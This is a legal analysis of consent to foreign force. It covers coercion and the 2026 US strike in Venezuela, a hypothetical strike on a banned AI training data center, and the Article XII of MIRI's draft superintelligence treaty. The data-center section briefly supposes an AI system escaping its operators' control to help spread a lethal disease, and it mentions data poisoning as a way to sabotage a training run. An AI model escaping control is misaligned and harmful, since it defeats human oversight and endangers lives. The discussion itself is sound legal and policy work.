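The rules on coercion come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 51, a state's consent to a treaty has no legal effect if someone obtained it by coercing the state's representative through acts or threats directed at that person. Article 52 covers coercion of the state itself, and makes a treaty void if it was procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter.

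A single episode can involve both. In March 1939, German leaders kept the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, in Berlin through the night and threatened to bomb Prague until he signed away his country's independence.

If Deeks is right that permission for a military strike usually amounts to an international agreement, these articles apply to it directly. If it is something less formal, they still apply by analogy, because the International Law Commission looks to the treaty rules for guidance on when consent is valid. It would be strange for the ban on obtaining treaties by threatening force to cover a fishing agreement but not permission to bomb the threatened state's territory.

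The January statements fit both articles. Trump and Rubio threatened Venezuela with more force, and they threatened the people running it with Maduro's fate. Both articles also require that the threats produced the consent to the June operation, which is harder to show. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened Rodríguez over Guerrero in particular.

Her government may have wanted Guerrero dead anyway, though the evidence is mixed. For years the Venezuelan authorities had let him and other inmates run Tocorón prison, where they built a zoo and a nightclub. But Maduro's government retook the prison in 2023, and Guerrero had been a fugitive since. Many of the same officials were still in power in 2026 and could have had their own reasons to help the Americans find him.

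Still, a threat can keep working without anyone repeating it. A president who heard in January that she could lose her freedom if she disobeyed did not need a reminder in June. Five months of friendly relations do not prove that the threat had lapsed, because Trump and Rubio had demanded cooperation.

The International Court of Justice dealt with a claim of this kind in 1973, in a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland. Iceland complained that it had made an earlier agreement while the Royal Navy was using force against it. The judges accepted that an agreement concluded under the threat or use of force is void, but they refused to consider a vague accusation without evidence. A charge against the United States would be much less vague, because its president and secretary of state made their threats in public. The only missing evidence is of a link between those threats and the permission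 for this strike.

Who has to supply that evidence depends partly on whether consent excuses force that would otherwise be unlawful, as in the Just Security article, or whether the ban covers only force used without consent. Either way, the better view is that Washington should not get the benefit of the doubt, because it made explicit threats and does not appear to have withdrawn them.

Rodríguez is unlikely to object to the June strike while she depends on American goodwill, but a later Venezuelan government could. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state can lose the right to challenge some defective treaties by accepting them, but this does not apply to treaties obtained by coercion. If the same rule governs consent to force, her government's cooperation would not stop a successor from calling the strike an unlawful use of force against Venezuela.

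An opinion article in Common Dreams treats every American claim of Venezuelan cooperation since January as legally suspect. This is a reasonable warning but too broad as a rule. Venezuela might have wanted to reopen embassies even without a threat. Each agreement therefore needs separate examination, with the closest scrutiny given to any permission to kill someone on Venezuelan soil.

### Pressure short of force

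Economic pressure does not void consent under Article 52. When states negotiated the Vienna Convention, a group of mostly developing countries proposed that the article also cover economic and political pressure. They withdrew the proposal in return for a declaration, outside the treaty, condemning such pressure. A host that permits a strike in exchange for aid or relief from sanctions has therefore given valid consent.

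The United States has considerable influence of this kind over Venezuela. In October 2026 it lifted its sanctions on Jorge Rodríguez, the president of the National Assembly and Delcy Rodríguez's brother, according to La Nación's *EE.UU. levanta las sanciones contra Jorge Rodríguez, presidente de la Asamblea Nacional* (2026). No public evidence connects that decision to the killing of Guerrero. Even if the two governments had traded one for the other, that would not be coercion under the Vienna rules.

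Regional law is stricter. The Charter of the Organization of American States (OAS), which Schmidt quotes in an analysis of American policy toward Venezuela, forbids using "coercive measures of an economic or political character" to force another state's will and obtain advantages from it. It also bars recognition of "special advantages" obtained by force or other coercion. One could argue that permission to bomb is such an advantage, but that rule appears in an article about the inviolability of territory and does not mention consent. Venezuela also announced in 2017 that it was leaving the OAS, so its position under the Charter is open to dispute.

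A naval blockade of the ports that export Venezuelan oil is a use of force, even though it can look like economic pressure of the kind a country applies by refusing to buy the oil. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes blockades for this reason.

Consent is also doubtful when the state offering cooperation intends to act anyway. After Guerrero's death, Trump promised to find gang leaders "anytime, anyplace". Suppose an American official tells a president that the United States will bomb a gang's camp whether or not she agrees, and she gives permission to save face. A strike without her consent would be a use of force against her state, so the official has threatened force, and her permission has little legal value. If he had threatened tariffs instead, her permission would probably be valid.

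Fear of a powerful neighbor is not enough to void consent. There has to be a threat, though it can be implied. This distinction matters for Mexico and Honduras, which the United States has reportedly pressed to accept military action against gangs. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said in May 2025 that Trump had offered to send troops and that she had refused. Both governments have since seen what happened to Maduro. If either agreed now, outsiders would need to know what Washington had said would happen if it refused.

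### Invitations from governments the intervening state installed

Even if nobody had threatened Rodríguez, she would still owe her office to an unlawful attack by the state she was helping. Intervening states have relied on consent from such governments before.

On November 1, 1956, Hungary's prime minister, Imre Nagy, declared his country neutral after demanding that Soviet troops leave. Three days later the Soviet army attacked Budapest. János Kádár, whom Soviet leaders had picked in Moscow, announced a rival government and asked for Soviet help. The UN General Assembly condemned the intervention and did not accept the credentials of Kádár's delegates until the early 1960s. By then he had long been in firm control, but this later control could not make his original invitation valid.

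In December 1979 Soviet troops killed Afghanistan's president, Hafizullah Amin, and installed Babrak Karmal, who also asked for Soviet help. The Afghan government had requested troops several times, as Moscow pointed out, but those requests did not include consent to kill Amin. The UN General Assembly deplored the intervention by 104 votes to 18.

The United States made a better version of the argument in Panama in 1989. President George H. W. Bush told Congress that Panama's democratically elected government had welcomed the invasion that overthrew General Manuel Noriega, but the General Assembly called the invasion a "flagrant violation of international law". Guillermo Endara had a real claim to office, unlike Kádár or Karmal, because he had apparently won an election that Noriega annulled. But he took the presidential oath on an American base as the invasion began, and he controlled nothing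 until American troops put him in power.

In each of these cases, the intervening state used the new government's invitation to justify the same operation that had installed it. Washington has not done that with Rodríguez. Nobody claims that she invited the January attack, and her government agreed to a separate operation five months later. She was already vice president when American forces came, not a leader they brought in from abroad, and most of the government she leads was already in place.

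There are other good arguments for her authority. She passes the test of effective control, which Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) describes as the traditional one. Her government runs the ministries and security forces, and other states deal with it. If it could not consent on Venezuela's behalf, nobody could, and the country could not have admitted foreign soldiers to dig for survivors after the twin earthquakes of June 24. MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) gives an official death toll of more than 2,500.

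Her position is also much stronger than that of Juan Guaidó, the opposition leader whom the United States and more than 20 other states recognized as Venezuela's interim president in 2019. The army stayed loyal to Maduro. Kritsiotis recounts in *Intervention and the Problematisation of Consent* that Guaidó's envoy still wrote to US Southern Command that May, welcoming "strategic and operational planning". An American strike based on Guaidó's consent would have relied on recognition alone, and Kritsiotis notes that premature recognition can itself lead to accusations of unlawful intervention.

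The main argument against Rodríguez's authority is that a state should not gain rights from its own unlawful act. The United States removed the president and then decided which Venezuelans it would work with. CSIS's *From Regime Change to Regime Management* reports that Washington thought an immediate handover to the opposition was unrealistic, because its leaders would have struggled to command a government and military full of Maduro's allies. Washington backed Rodríguez, expecting that it could reason with her. Unlike Iraq's government after the 2003 invasion, Rodríguez has no endorsement from the Security Council, and several Council members condemned the attack that brought her to office.

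Rodríguez's constitutional claim has weakened since the strike. Her 180-day interim mandate was due to expire on July 3, three weeks after Trump announced Guerrero's death. She was still in office in October, when Washington expected her to declare the presidency vacant in 2027, according to La Verdad's *EE. UU. espera que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026). A host state does not look very independent when its president is expected to leave on the intervening state's schedule. The United States would find it harder to defend a new strike on the basis of her consent than the June strike, at least if her title under Venezuelan law matters.

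Trump's repeated claim about Venezuela that "we're in charge" also weakens the American case. If it were true, Venezuela might be under occupation, and its officials' consent would be little more than the United States consenting to its own actions. Shannon Brincat, an Australian scholar of international relations, told SBS News that American management of Venezuela's oil could be strong evidence of occupation. The January article in Just Security considered an occupation unlikely, because no American troops held territory and Venezuelan officials might not obey. That view remains more plausible, but to rely on it the United States would have to admit that it does not run the country.

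The best answer is that Rodríguez can consent on Venezuela's behalf, but that her consent deserves much less weight when she gives it to the United States. If she asked Brazil for help against a gang, Brazil could reasonably rely on her request, because Brazil did not remove her predecessor or threaten her. This approach prevents the United States from benefiting from the wrong it did to Venezuela, without taking away Venezuela's ability to consent.

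### What Washington has not explained

Tess Bridgeman, Michael Schmitt, Ryan Goodman and Brian Finucane, American specialists in national security or international law, published 22 questions for the US government in Just Security a few days after the June announcement. They asked what basis it had for believing that Venezuela had consented without coercion. They accept that the two governments' statements suggest active collaboration, which is stronger evidence of consent than silence would be. But they think the January attack and the power imbalance between the two countries leave serious doubt about whether the consent was free.

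The authors also asked what exactly Venezuela agreed to, when the governments made their agreement, what each one did in the operation, and whether anyone considered capturing Guerrero. They asked for Venezuela's own legal basis because they agree with Hathaway and colleagues that a host can permit only what it could lawfully do itself. In its communiqué, Venezuela described Guerrero as the head of a criminal organization and did not claim an armed conflict with it. The authors also asked whether the killing was murder under US military law, whether it broke the presidential order against assassination, and whether Trump had reported it to Congress within 48 hours.

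The US government does not appear to have published a legal basis for the strike. Its earlier claims about Tren de Aragua suggest that it would invoke self-defense. After the first American strike on an alleged drug boat, in September 2025, Trump told Congress that he had acted in self-defense under his constitutional powers (McBrien 2025, *Trump Offers First Legal Justification for Venezuela Boat Strike*). The next month, an American representative told the Security Council that the cartels' actions amounted to an armed attack. Almost all international lawyers reject that argument for drug trafficking. It would be especially weak for a strike inside Venezuela, because the government there was plainly willing to act against Guerrero.

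The administration has also told American courts that Tren de Aragua acts at the direction of Venezuela's government. It needed that claim to deport alleged gang members under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law that applies only to invasions or incursions by a foreign government. A declassified American intelligence assessment had already contradicted the claim, which is even harder to believe now that Trump says he closely coordinated the attack on the gang's leader with that same government. Venezuela's consent is the most plausible legal basis left for the strike, but the United States has not yet said that it relies on that consent.

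## A rogue private data center: could the host invite a strike?

In this hypothetical case, a company is training an AI system in a large data center, in breach of a national ban. The regulator orders a shutdown, but the company continues training. The host state's president then asks a foreign state to destroy the site from the air, and the foreign state agrees.

The president can waive her own state's objection to the strike, but not the rights of the people inside the building. In most versions of the case, the police could stop the training run without killing anyone. A strike at her request could most easily be lawful if the building were empty, or if it had become a military target in a war already under way.

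### From the request to the target

The regulator that issued the shutdown order almost certainly has no power to invite a foreign air force, but the president normally does. The host's constitution may also require the legislature's approval. Guatemala's president, for example, said that his congress had to approve joint operations with foreign forces.

A careful request would name the building, the permitted weapons and the date permission expires, and would allow the strike only after everyone had left. It would also state that permission ends if the company complies. Uganda exceeded Congo's consent when it turned from fighting rebels to seizing towns. Bombing the data center even an hour after the company had switched off its machines would likewise exceed the host's consent.

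If the president was free to refuse, her consent settles the question under Article 2(4) as far as the host is concerned. Her consent would carry very little legal weight if the foreign state had threatened to bomb the site anyway. That state could not easily claim self-defense either. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. A company with no plan to attack anyone is even harder to describe as an attacker.

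The standoff is also not an armed conflict under the *Tadić* test, because a company that breaks the law by ignoring its regulator is not fighting anyone. Law-enforcement rules therefore apply to the foreign pilots as much as to the host's police.

The host's domestic law may rule out the strike before human rights law is even considered. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weaponry against a natural disaster or a grave accident. The court relaxed that rule in 2012, but only for exceptional catastrophes. On the view of Hathaway and colleagues, a government that is not allowed to bomb a building itself can't ask another state to do it. Just Security's *Attacking Drug Cartels in the Territory of Another State*, an article on possible American strikes in Latin America, reaches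 the same conclusion and adds that a host that consents to a human rights violation may be responsible for assisting it.

A government that has the power to use heavy weapons at home still needs a law that limits their use. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017) concerned the 2004 siege of a school in Beslan. The court criticized Russia's terrorism law because it let troops use weapons without specifying which ones or clearly limiting force to what was absolutely necessary, and because it gave them almost complete immunity for the harm they caused. By that standard, a one-line emergency power to take "all measures" against a data center would not be enough. The statute would have to set out who can order a site's destruction, what warnings must come first and which weapons are allowed.

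The last step is to estimate the harm. The largest data centers are often the size of small cities, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), an article from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. A site that only trains AI models may serve no one else. But a commercial site may also run software for hospitals or water supply, and planners would have to find out whether it does. Moffet and Travers note in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that a 2021 fire at one data center in Strasbourg took 3.6 million web pages offline.

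Human rights law protects the machines much less than the people, because the right to property is much less strict than the right to life. It forbids only arbitrary destruction, so a state may destroy property if it has a legitimate aim and a legal basis, and if no lesser measure would be enough. Just Security gives the example of American agents spraying drug crops with the host's consent, using a pesticide that does not hurt people. By the same reasoning, a foreign state could probably destroy an unoccupied data center at the host's request if the host's law allowed it and seizing the equipment would not be enough.

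### Turning it off without a bomb

A data center is unusually easy to stop because it needs so much electricity. A large AI data center might realistically draw 300 megawatts, about as much as 250,000 American homes use on average. That power usually arrives through a few high-voltage lines and a substation, so the grid operator can disconnect the site in minutes without anyone entering the building.

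Backup power would delay the shutdown, but probably not for long. Batteries typically last only until the generators start. To supply 300 megawatts, diesel generators would burn about 75,000 liters of fuel an hour, roughly two road tankers' worth. A site might store enough for a day or two, and police could stop further deliveries at the gate. The operator may also have bought generators for only part of the load, since a training run can resume from its last saved copy after a power cut. A site with its own gas turbines could run for much longer, but the gas usually comes through a pipeline that someone can shut off.

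Cutting the power leaves the saved copy intact, and the company could use it to restart the run elsewhere, so the police would want to enter the site. With a warrant, they could seize the drives, remove the chips and arrest the managers. A court could also freeze the managers' bank accounts. Cutting the site's network cables first would make it much harder to send the system abroad before the police arrived, though it would not stop the training.

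If the host lacks engineers who can verify that the run has stopped, it can invite foreign ones, which is a much smaller request than an air strike. Just Security points to the 1988 UN convention on drug trafficking, under which states may form joint teams whose foreign members act only as the host's authorities allow. The convention does not cover AI, but the host could copy its terms into an agreement about the data center.

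Foreign specialists might also be able to disable the run remotely. One method Corn and Jensen discuss is data poisoning, or corrupting the training data so that the system learns the wrong things. They think most cyber operations fall below the threshold of force, even those that disrupt the target. This threshold matters little inside the host's borders if the host has consented. It matters more if the company has moved part of the run to servers in a country that has not consented, though even an operation below the threshold may breach the rule against coercive intervention there.

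If all this fails, the government can order everyone out, check that the building is empty and destroy the machines. It would rarely need foreign aircraft for this, because a government that controls the street outside can destroy the computers itself. A demolition team can also see who is still inside, which a pilot can't.

The law does not require the authorities to try each of these methods, however hopeless or slow, but they would have to explain why each one would have failed. The fact that the company had ignored a letter would explain very little.

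### If the run threatens many lives

The case for a strike is strongest if the training run will soon put many lives at risk. Suppose the government's scientists believe that the system, once trained, could escape its operators' control and help spread a lethal disease. The run will finish tonight, and the company plans to copy the trained system to servers abroad. The government may then be unable to get a warrant in time.

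Declaring an emergency would not let the host state suspend the right to life. The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) states that governments may not do so even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The most detailed cases on heavy force in law enforcement come from the European Court of Human Rights. Its judgments bind only European states, but they are a good guide to how a court elsewhere might reason. The European Convention on Human Rights permits potentially lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" for one of a short list of purposes, including defending people from unlawful violence.

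The European Court of Human Rights does not require governments to wait until the last possible moment before using lethal force. In *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), it examined the siege of a Moscow theater in October 2002. Armed Chechen separatists were holding several hundred people and had wired the main hall with explosives. After three days, Russian forces pumped in a gas to put everyone to sleep, then stormed the building. About 125 hostages died, mostly from the gas. The court accepted the decision to storm because there was "a real, serious and immediate risk of mass human losses". The hostages' families argued that the danger was not imminent, since the gunmen were still releasing people, but the court held that the authorities could reasonably have thought that lethal force was "sooner or later unavoidable".

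That phrase helps advocates of a strike, since it suggests that a government may act at its last good opportunity. But the theater already contained gunmen and bombs. A training run kills no one unless the company finishes the system, the system escapes or someone releases it, and it then causes deaths that nobody manages to prevent. Just Security argues that drug shipments don't justify killing smugglers, because a threat to life must be "direct, immediate, and specific" and too many steps separate the boat from the overdose. The AI case is stronger if the scientists can show that the system will act by itself as soon as it is trained. If the danger begins only when the company releases it, the police have until then to get in.

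The European judges also give governments less leeway when they have had time to prepare. The theater siege took Russia by surprise, and its forces did not control the inside of the building. The judges therefore deferred to Russia on the assault itself, but they examined the rescue plan much more closely and found it badly flawed. Large training runs usually last weeks or months, and in this case the regulator knew enough to issue an order. A government that let the run continue until its last night would have caused much of the emergency itself.

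### When the experts are not sure

Few governments would have conclusive evidence that an unfinished AI system was about to kill people. *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995) shows how they should handle that doubt. In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army who were planning a bombing. The soldiers' superiors had told them that there was a bomb in a parked car and that any of the three could set it off by pressing a button. In fact, the three were unarmed, none carried a detonator, and the car held no bomb.

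The European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated the right to life through the way it ran the operation. It did not blame the soldiers, who had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. The authorities had names and photographs of the three suspects but did not stop them at the border. A soldier who was not an explosives expert had looked briefly at the outside of the car and suspected a bomb, but the men who fired were told that there definitely was one. The judges concluded that the authorities had passed on "a series of working hypotheses" as certainties, which made the killings almost unavoidable.

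The same thing could easily happen with an AI system. A government laboratory reports that it cannot rule out that the system could help design a pathogen. A minister tells the president that the system can do it, and the president tells her foreign ally that it will. The pilot who drops the bomb may honestly believe, with no reason for doubt, that he is preventing an epidemic, but both governments would still have to answer for turning the laboratory's uncertainty into a certainty. The host should give its ally the laboratory's findings, including its estimate of the probability and the views of any scientists who disagreed, and the ally should have its own experts read them.

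*Finogenov* confirms that a government does not have to be certain that a disaster will happen before it uses force. The hostages' families told the European Court of Human Rights that experts had put the risk of all the explosives detonating in a chain reaction at between 3.7 and 14 percent, and the judges still accepted the decision to storm. Those figures are not a legal threshold. They come from the families' account of an examination done after the siege, and they do not measure how likely the gunmen were to set off a bomb.

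Everyone agreed that the theater bombs could kill, but serious scientists might deny that an AI system was dangerous at all. The German constitutional judges ruled on a related question. According to their headnotes, printed in *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen § 14 Abs. 3 des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes (LuftSiG)* (2006), the federal government may deploy the army before a disaster happens only if the disaster is almost certain.

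The government could argue that a 1 percent chance of a million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, far more than the forty technicians on the night shift. This argument has moral force, and anyone who dismisses it should say what probability would change their mind. But the courts have not accepted it as a test, and it supports a strike only when nothing milder would work in time. If cutting the power would also stop the run, it would save the same 10,000 expected lives without killing the technicians.

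The best rule is that weaker evidence can justify only milder measures. Disputed evidence is a good enough reason to cut the power immediately, because the company would lose only some time and money if the government were mistaken, but it is a poor reason to kill people. A government that takes low-probability risks seriously should therefore act early, while the mild measures still work.

### Bombs and innocent people

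Even a real and immediate threat does not justify every weapon. At Beslan, attackers took more than 1,100 hostages in a school, about 800 of them children. When explosions went off in the gymnasium and the attackers began shooting at people who fled, security forces fired a tank cannon, grenade launchers and flame-throwers at the building while, on the evidence, hostages were still inside with the attackers. More than 300 people died. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the explosions and shooting justified the decision to use force, but held that the use of such weapons was not absolutely necessary and violated the right to life.

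Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was stricter. After the September 11 attacks, Germany passed a law that let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers were about to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. The court struck down the law because it violated the right to life and the human dignity of the innocent people on board. According to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the federal parliament also had no power to pass such a rule.

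In *Finogenov*, the European Court of Human Rights distinguished the Moscow theater siege from the hijacked airliner in the German ruling. The gas was dangerous, but the security forces did not intend it to kill, and it left the hostages "a high chance of survival" if the rescue went well. Passengers on an airliner that is shot down have no such chance. People in a server hall hit by a missile are much closer to those passengers than to the hostages in the theater.

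The German ruling protects innocent people such as those passengers. A cleaner at the data center is innocent in that sense, but an engineer who knowingly keeps a lethal system running is not. If only such engineers were left in the building, the ruling might not forbid an attack. But the European test of absolute necessity would still apply, and an attack would be hard to justify under it because the engineers are usually easy to arrest.

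A strike on an occupied site could therefore meet the European standard only very rarely. There would have to be a real and immediate threat to life that milder methods had failed to stop or were plainly too slow to stop. The planners would also have to warn the staff if they could, choose the least deadly target, such as the generators or the cooling plant, and strike when few people were nearby. Even then, a German court would probably forbid the strike if innocent people were certain to die.

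The strike would also have to work. In *Finogenov* the judges asked whether the gas could reduce the risk of an explosion and found that it could. If the company already has copies of the system on servers abroad, bombing one building may kill the technicians without reducing the danger.

### Unarmed staff, then armed guards

If unarmed staff are running the site in a city that the police control, the strike would be unlawful. The president's consent would still remove the host's own complaint under Article 2(4), at least on Henriksen's view, but the two governments would have killed people who threatened nobody and whom the police could easily have arrested. In *Finogenov* the European Court of Human Rights repeated its general rule that lethal force is unnecessary against a suspect who poses no threat to life and is not suspected of a violent offense, and defying an AI regulator is not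 a violent offense. Even if the run threatened many lives, the police could almost certainly reach the power supply before a foreign air force could plan a raid.

The answer changes only a little if the company posts armed guards who resist. If a guard aims a rifle at an officer, the police may shoot him if nothing less would protect the officer, but they may not shoot the technician behind him. If the host's police can't handle the guards, the president may invite a foreign assault team, which would have to follow the same rules. She may not invite a bombing raid on a building where guards and staff are mixed together, because that would repeat the mistake made at Beslan. Unless the run is about to become dangerous, the police can also cut the power and wait.

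A firefight at the gate would not meet the *Tadić* test, but the test might be met if the company had several hundred men under a real command and they held off the host's troops for weeks. The law of war would then allow attacks on the fighters. The technicians would remain civilians, and the data center would be a lawful target only if it contributed to the fighting.

### A site behind insurgent lines

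If an insurgent army holds the territory, there is already an armed conflict and the police can't reach the building. The recognized government can still consent to foreign force there, as Mali's did after it lost control of the north. It is difficult to determine whether the data center is a military target, but a recent case helps.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged, possibly by a drone that hit something nearby. Iranian state television said the purpose was to identify the centers' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran a few days later.

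Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies the standard definition of a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. For a data center, present use and purpose (intended future use) matter most. A center that stores military intelligence or runs targeting software for the armed forces qualifies, but one that stores personnel files for park rangers does not. A contract between the owner and the military isn't enough by itself, because the building struck must itself serve the military or be intended to.

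Past training is not enough either. If a data center trained a military AI system before the war and now does something else, destroying it does not weaken the enemy's forces. If the attacker is unsure, it must treat the building as civilian and resolve the doubt before attacking. It can't bomb a data center to find out what it is for, which is roughly what Iranian television said had happened.

Nobody has published evidence that any military was using the Amazon centers, so Just Security declines to give a final verdict on the strikes. Moffet and Travers call them likely war crimes. They think attacks on data centers are generally prohibited because a missile cannot hit the military servers without also hitting the civilian ones beside them. They are right that the harm can spread far, for instance to hospitals that keep patient records in the centers. But their rule is too broad, because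 under the usual view a building that the military actually uses is a lawful target even if civilians use it too, as long as the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

States disagree about how to count that harm when one building serves both military and civilian users. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as military, so they do not count damage to the civilian servers inside, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. Both approaches count injuries to people and damage to other buildings. The attacker must also consider foreseeable indirect effects, such as deaths at a hospital that loses its software. Inconvenience alone does not count, so a banking app outage lasting a day matters only if people go hungry as a result.

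All of this applies only in an armed conflict. Just Security first establishes that Iran started one with both Gulf states when it bombarded them. Without an armed conflict, no one is entitled to attack military objectives, and the definition can't turn a company's data center into a target. The definition also doesn't cover everything dangerous. A chemical plant about to leak may threaten more lives than a barracks, but it is not contributing to military action.

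So a foreign state could lawfully bomb the site behind insurgent lines, at the host's request, if the insurgents were using it to guide their drones or had firm plans to use the new AI system in their campaign. If they only controlled the area and taxed the company, most states would still consider the building civilian, although the United States more readily treats objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as targets. Whether the training run was banned would not matter, because the site's status as a target would depend on how the insurgents used it or planned to use it.

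The staff would normally still be civilians. According to Hickey and colleagues, the Red Cross would treat them as taking a direct part in the fighting only if they commit an act that is likely to cause a certain level of harm, causes it directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. Someone who uses the system to direct an insurgent attack meets that test, but a technician who replaces broken drives for the company does not. The planners would have to count the technician when weighing the expected harm, and consider milder methods that offered the same advantage. For example, the government may still be able to cut the site's power, because power lines often cross front lines.

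A harder case is a site that the insurgents do not use but that threatens many lives. The law of war would forbid attacking it because it is a civilian object. The host might argue that it was enforcing its criminal law in a place its police couldn't reach, so the strict police standard applied. That argument is reasonable for an empty building, since milder methods are unavailable. It is much weaker if people are inside, and no court has settled the question.

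### A site with a foreign owner

The host's consent removes only the host's own legal objection to the strike. If a foreign company owns the site, bombing it is not normally a use of force against the state where the company is registered, though Just Security notes a debate about attacks that single out private targets because of their nationality. That state can still take up the claims of the company and of any of its citizens killed in the strike. It may also be best placed to prevent the strike, because it can order the parent company to stop the run. Whoever owns the site, the host can invite the destruction of an empty building if its own law allows that, but it cannot invite the killing of the staff.

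If a foreign government owns the site, the host should not invite a strike without that government's agreement. This is clear when a treaty protects the data center much as the law protects an embassy. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of its government records in a Luxembourg data center under a 2017 agreement that makes the premises inviolable.

The law is less clear when a foreign government owns an ordinary commercial data center. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression covers attacks on another state's armed forces and on its marine and air fleets. It does not mention commercial buildings abroad, but its list is not exhaustive. The intervening state could argue that the owner accepted the host's laws when it built there. The owner could reply that a missile aimed at its property is force against it, whatever the host agreed to. The owner has the stronger argument if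 it runs the site for public purposes, and it might respond with force. A safer course is for the host to withdraw the site's license, cut its power and give the owner a deadline to remove its equipment.

### Who can still claim

Foreign investors can often sue the host even if their own government takes no action. Hickey and colleagues explain that many investment treaties let a company bring a claim directly against the host before an international tribunal. These treaties typically require the host to take reasonable care to protect foreign investments from harm, and a host that asks an air force to bomb an investment has plainly breached that duty. Most also require compensation for expropriation. A company that had a contract with the host may have a further claim in arbitration, and it can enforce an award against the host's commercial assets in more than 170 countries, although state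 immunity may protect some of those assets.

The host would have good defenses against a claim by the company. Many treaties contain exceptions for essential security interests, and a company that defied a lawful order is not a sympathetic claimant. Shutting down a banned training run would probably not require compensation, but destroying the equipment might if the host could have seized it instead. The chips in a large AI data center can be worth several billion dollars. Lenders, landlords and the site's other customers may have done nothing wrong, and some could have claims of their own.

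The host's consent does not waive any of these claims, but it can settle which state pays them. An intervening state would be wise to insist that the host promise in writing to cover them. That promise would bind the host without reducing the claimants' rights.

The families of the dead have the strongest claim in principle, but they may have the most trouble bringing it. They can sue the host for inviting the strike, because it has a duty to protect life throughout its territory. They may also want to sue the state that fired the missile. In *Case of Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia did not have jurisdiction over South Ossetia during the five days of active fighting in its 2008 war with Georgia. A photojournalist died in that fighting, and the court still found that Russia had violated the Convention by failing to investigate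 his death effectively.

A state that bombed a data center in peacetime would find it harder to rely on that ruling, because the case concerned open war, not a planned strike on a single building. In 2021 the same court held Russia responsible for the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London, so a targeted killing abroad can fall within its jurisdiction. Families outside Europe would have no such court for claims against a foreign air force, and might have to depend on the host that had invited it.

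Both governments should at least expect an investigation. The European Court of Human Rights held in *McCann* that the right to life requires an effective official investigation when agents of the state kill someone. A host that invites a strike should therefore make its consent conditional on the intervening state preserving its intelligence and targeting records and handing them over. The court refused to award damages to the families in *McCann* because the three people killed had been planning to plant a bomb, an objection that would not apply to the family of a night-shift technician killed at a data center.

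## AI treaties: consent given in advance

In the data center case, the host's president had to decide whether to consent to a strike while the company was still training its system. A treaty might settle the matter years earlier. If the host had joined an agreement that lets members destroy banned AI projects, an intervening state could argue that it already had permission and did not need to ask her. This would be advance consent, which a state gives in a treaty before anyone knows where, when or against whom foreign forces will act.

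In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft agreement detailed enough to test the argument. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. Article XII covers what members may do if someone tries to build superintelligence anyway.

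### Who may strike, and on what evidence

Article XII lets any member state take "Protective Actions" on its own judgment, without a vote or the approval of the Executive Council, the governing body whose first members would be the United States and China. The target may be "a State or other actor", inside or outside the membership, so it can be a private company. The acting state needs "credible evidence" that the target is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Article XII does not define "credible evidence" or require anyone else to check the evidence before the state acts.

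Some of the underlying prohibitions have low thresholds. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. A breach alone does not justify a Protective Action, because the activity must also be aimed at superintelligence. But a Protective Action might in principle target a single room that a few police officers could clear.

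The permitted measures range from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the acting state should first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may not use the operation to take territory or change a government, and it must stop once the threat has ended. It must also publish a statement naming its targets and its conditions for stopping, though only "as soon as security permits". The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

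Members must minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Law-enforcement rules, which would govern a strike on a company in peacetime, contain no exception for mission requirements.

Article XII does not require the acting state to ask the host first. Other articles provide for contact with the host but do not make it a condition of attacking. Under Article XI, a member that suspects another can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. Under Article X, the Executive Council can call for an inspection by consensus, and the host must then admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that members will wait for a ruling before they attack, but accept that no agreement can make them wait.

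### Does Article XII contain consent at all?

The draft relies on self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, not on the host's consent. Abecassis, one of its authors, calls the arrangement a "defensive military coalition". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the agreement "acknowledges the right of states" to carry out narrow cyber and military operations if other methods fail, which suggests that its parties are recognizing a right other states already have rather than granting them a new one.

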